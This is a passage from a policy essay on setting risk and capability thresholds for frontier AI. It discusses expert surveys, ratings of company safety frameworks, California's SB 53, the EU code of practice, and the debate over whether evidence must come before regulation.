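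One argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

Another objection is that a general-purpose technology has too many consequences for its maker to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can limit which harms count, for example to single large events for which no other company could be held responsible. They also concede that agreeing on an acceptable level means putting a value on human lives and future generations. But companies already make that judgement implicitly whenever they release a model.

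The remaining objection is that a company that must meet a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate people to estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can adjust the overall estimate to fit the limit. This protects against one biased assessor but not against a shared bias. If five assessors each lower their figure by a fifth, the overall estimate, which is the product of the five figures, falls by about two-thirds.

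Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Risk estimates should inform these decisions without determining them. A company could keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capability is very beneficial or the risk estimate looks unreliable. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it gives companies back much of the freedom to rationalise their decisions that risk thresholds were supposed to remove.

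### Choosing an acceptable level

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some have looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Many regulators have settled on a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as the limit for the risk to one person. They agree much less about disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a study in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years. A legislature looking for a limit to copy for mass-casualty AI attacks could therefore find precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000.

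Weighing benefits is also difficult. Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death by looking at aviation, and they used airline companies' revenue as the measure of benefit. An AI company's revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

A limit also depends on which events it covers and over what period. American space regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. An AI developer with a separate one-percentage-point limit for each of ten kinds of cyberattack could raise the total risk by almost ten percentage points without exceeding any single limit. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning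 but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Two limits may work better than one when estimates are poor. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these levels, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Because the upper limit is 100 times the lower one, a tenfold error in an estimate cannot cause a broadly acceptable risk to be classed as unacceptable.

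### Risk estimates since 2024

Work since 2024 mostly supports the conclusion that decisions should not rest on risk estimates alone. In Murray and colleagues' cyber study, human and simulated experts' estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. Forecasters expected far more novices to finish the biology trial's tasks than actually did. Ziosi and colleagues find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models.

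Anterola and colleagues follow this advice by presenting their estimate of cyber harm as a way to decide where to set capability thresholds, and they state that it does not determine whether to release a model. But their figures show that even this more modest use can fail. If Claude Mythos Preview had never completed the simulated attack, their estimate for public access would still have been $49.9 billion of added harm a year. A regulator who wanted to set a maximum score that kept added harm below $1 billion a year would find that even a score of zero was too high. The estimate is more useful for deciding who may use the model, since restricting access reduces the estimated harm far more than lowering the score does.

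Anterola and colleagues could not produce any estimate for biological weapons, so comparing cyber and biological risks in one unit is not yet possible.

Capability tests have also proved less reliable than the 2024 argument assumed. Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds partly because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute has produced three different counts for the same model on the same simulated attack, and benchmarks can saturate within a year. Capability thresholds still have the advantage because more attempts or a new benchmark can fix these problems, whereas researchers can't repeat a pandemic to refine a risk estimate.

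### Who decides and who checks

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds. Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists for a study published with the OECD and the University of Oxford in August 2025, and these specialists were less willing to leave thresholds to governments alone. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's expert network and 111 were other AI researchers. Respondents who gave their background were spread fairly evenly across universities, government, business and civil society, but almost a third lived in the United States. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

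| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds them | 1.28 |
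| State bodies should check | 0.89 |
| Companies should check | 0.79 |

The least popular arrangement, in which companies alone set the thresholds, is close to current practice. The two statements with the most support were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). A panel that includes companies doesn't remove those conflicts. A legislature could take advice from such a panel and still make the decision itself, and voters could then hold legislators responsible for it.

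Business respondents differed from the others on some of the points most relevant to a legal limit. They were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others were mildly in favour (0.70). They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). About a fifth of respondents came from business, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

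The survey also supports treating a risk estimate as a reason for closer scrutiny. On average, respondents strongly agreed that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but were neutral about a strict rule that would forbid its release (0.00).

### What companies have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). The table gives the scores overall, for analysing and evaluating risk, and, within that category, for defining a *risk tolerance*, the most risk a company will accept.

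| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | Below 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | Below 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | Below 10% |
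| Magic | 11% | 14% | Below 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | Below 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | Below 10% |

None of the companies stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. The highest score on that criterion was 10%. Meta received it for hoping that people would get better at quantifying risk, and OpenAI and Magic received it for partly quantifying severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's figures, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain attacks, are much closer to those in SB 53. Neither OpenAI nor xAI says how likely such a disaster would have to be before it stopped, so either definition is compatible with accepting a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

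Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. It would score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, so copying others would help less with setting limits than with most other parts of a framework.

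The ratings cover what companies promise in writing, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly. A company also scores points for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, whose organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which placed third. But the researchers publish their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them. The finding that no company has stated an acceptable probability of disaster depends little on how strict the scoring is.

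### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic's leading score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. That version's lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. This wording is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how much help is significant or how to measure it.

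The measurements don't settle the question. Anthropic's trials were small, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not show whether AI helped novices a great deal or hindered them. Anthropic treated its threshold as provisionally crossed in May 2025. In its April 2026 system card, a published report on a model's abilities and risks, the company acknowledges that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes.

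Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests would decide the matter. The argument for this flexibility is that tests become outdated quickly, as Cybench did. A policy tied to an outdated test might force a company to restrict a harmless model or allow it to release a dangerous one.

A company that chooses the test after seeing the model can choose one that gives a convenient result, which is why Koessler and colleagues want limits stated in advance. Stelling and colleagues add that when a company changes its framework without explaining why, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a weaker commitment. They gave Anthropic full marks for specifying how often it would test its models, but that commitment doesn't define what result would cross the threshold.

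A company could meet both concerns by publishing the tests and cut-offs for each model before testing starts, and revising them only for the next model. It would still need a rule for unclear results. The cautious rule is to apply the stronger safeguards whenever the tests cannot rule out the danger, as Anthropic did in May 2025. But if every new model gives an unclear result, the tests no longer affect which safeguards the company applies.

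### Enforcement in California and Europe

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the state sets no shared limit on capability or risk. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A company can break the promise "we will pause training", but "we may consider pausing" is probably too vague to break. Companies that make more precise commitments therefore face more legal risk.

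xAI's framework illustrates the problem, although the case happened before SB 53 took effect. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI may have had good reasons for the change. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such a deletion would therefore be public, but the law does not forbid it.

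The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for the companies concerned. The heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European code of practice also goes further by requiring each company that signs it to set measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. The company may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's reach, and the company must explain how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed. This closely matches Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capabilities and use risk estimates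 as support. But the company still proposes the acceptable level of risk. The EU's AI Office receives the framework and can challenge it, though it has no common number to compare it with.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would make testing before release mandatory, but Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique named after OpenAI's document, that the government's evaluator could not block a release. If the evaluator missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Independent auditors would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently, because there are only about five leading developers.

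### Whether measurement has to come first

Some researchers and politicians think governments should not set limits until they have better evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, California's earlier AI safety bill. A limit without a sound measure behind it can stop useful work for no benefit, and companies can learn to stay below it without becoming safer. The survey's respondents shared the second worry, agreeing with an average of 1.20 that thresholds are open to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

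Khan raises the more basic difficulty that OpenAI's plan would require companies to assess their progress towards AI that improves itself, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. A duty to report that progress cannot bind anyone until researchers agree on a measure.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that governments will not get good evidence simply by waiting for it. Companies decide what to publish about their own systems, and they pay for much of the research. They also have a legal reason not to document dangers, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. Some harms are hard to study, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was lost in 1986. By the arithmetic used earlier for failed attacks, nine successes in a row rule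 out only failure rates above about 28%.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' long campaigns to delay regulation, and they complain that five of the 17 researchers failed to disclose ties to industry. The comparison shows that an industry can use such calls dishonestly, but neither point shows that the calls are wrong in this case.

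Casper and colleagues make their strongest point by distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models. *Process* rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report an accident. The paper accepts that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. It argues that weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 process rules, including independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States one.

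Given this distinction, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence but signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information. Even an arbitrary number can be good enough to trigger such duties. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Nobody has shown that danger begins at either number. If the threshold is too low, some harmless developers will have to do extra paperwork. Casper and colleagues call that burden practically negligible for registration, but some process rules are more demanding. Khan warns that audits and tests before release could act as a toll on new companies, depending on where the threshold is and who pays.

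The remaining disagreement is about catastrophes. Reports can improve estimates of fraud or ordinary hacking because these harms happen often, but they may provide no direct evidence about an engineered pandemic until one occurs. A government that refuses to set any substantive limit without such evidence is in effect accepting the risk. Proposals such as OpenAI's November plan for limits on superintelligence are attempts to act before that evidence exists.

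### Reporting duties and provisional limits

Khan considers reporting the part of OpenAI's plan closest to ready, because Congress could build on the companies' existing reports and on the formats in SB 53 and the European code. A law would still have to specify what each report contains, when it is due and who settles disputes about what a company may leave out. Khan proposes that companies also give regulators a complete, confidential version so that officials can check the public one against it.

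Reports should include every attempt at a test, the computing budget and the exact model version, so that officials can compare results when they later set a threshold. A reporting duty also needs its own definitions. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents were serious enough to report.

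A government that doesn't want to wait for the reports could set a provisional limit with a review date. The consequence of crossing it should match the strength of the evidence. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify the regulator, run more thorough tests or ask for permission to continue. These steps do much less harm than a ban if the limit is wrong, and they give officials information for the review.

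The review has to be fast enough to keep up with the models. Under American law, an agency that changes a binding rule usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and explain its decision. Khan defends this process because it makes it harder for regulated companies to shape the rules privately. But if the indicator doubles every four months, it will be eight times as high by the end of a year-long revision. A legislature could reduce the delay by writing the outcome, the consequence and the method of revision into law, and letting an agency update the test and the cut-off through a quicker procedure.

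A provisional limit should stay in force until officials replace it, even if the review is late. If it expired automatically, developers that dislike it would gain from delay. Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's proposal to override state laws, because Congress could cancel working rules in California years before there are federal tests to replace them. If the limit stays in force, developers that consider it too strict have a reason to produce better evidence, as chemical manufacturers do when a larger animal study could justify a looser limit.
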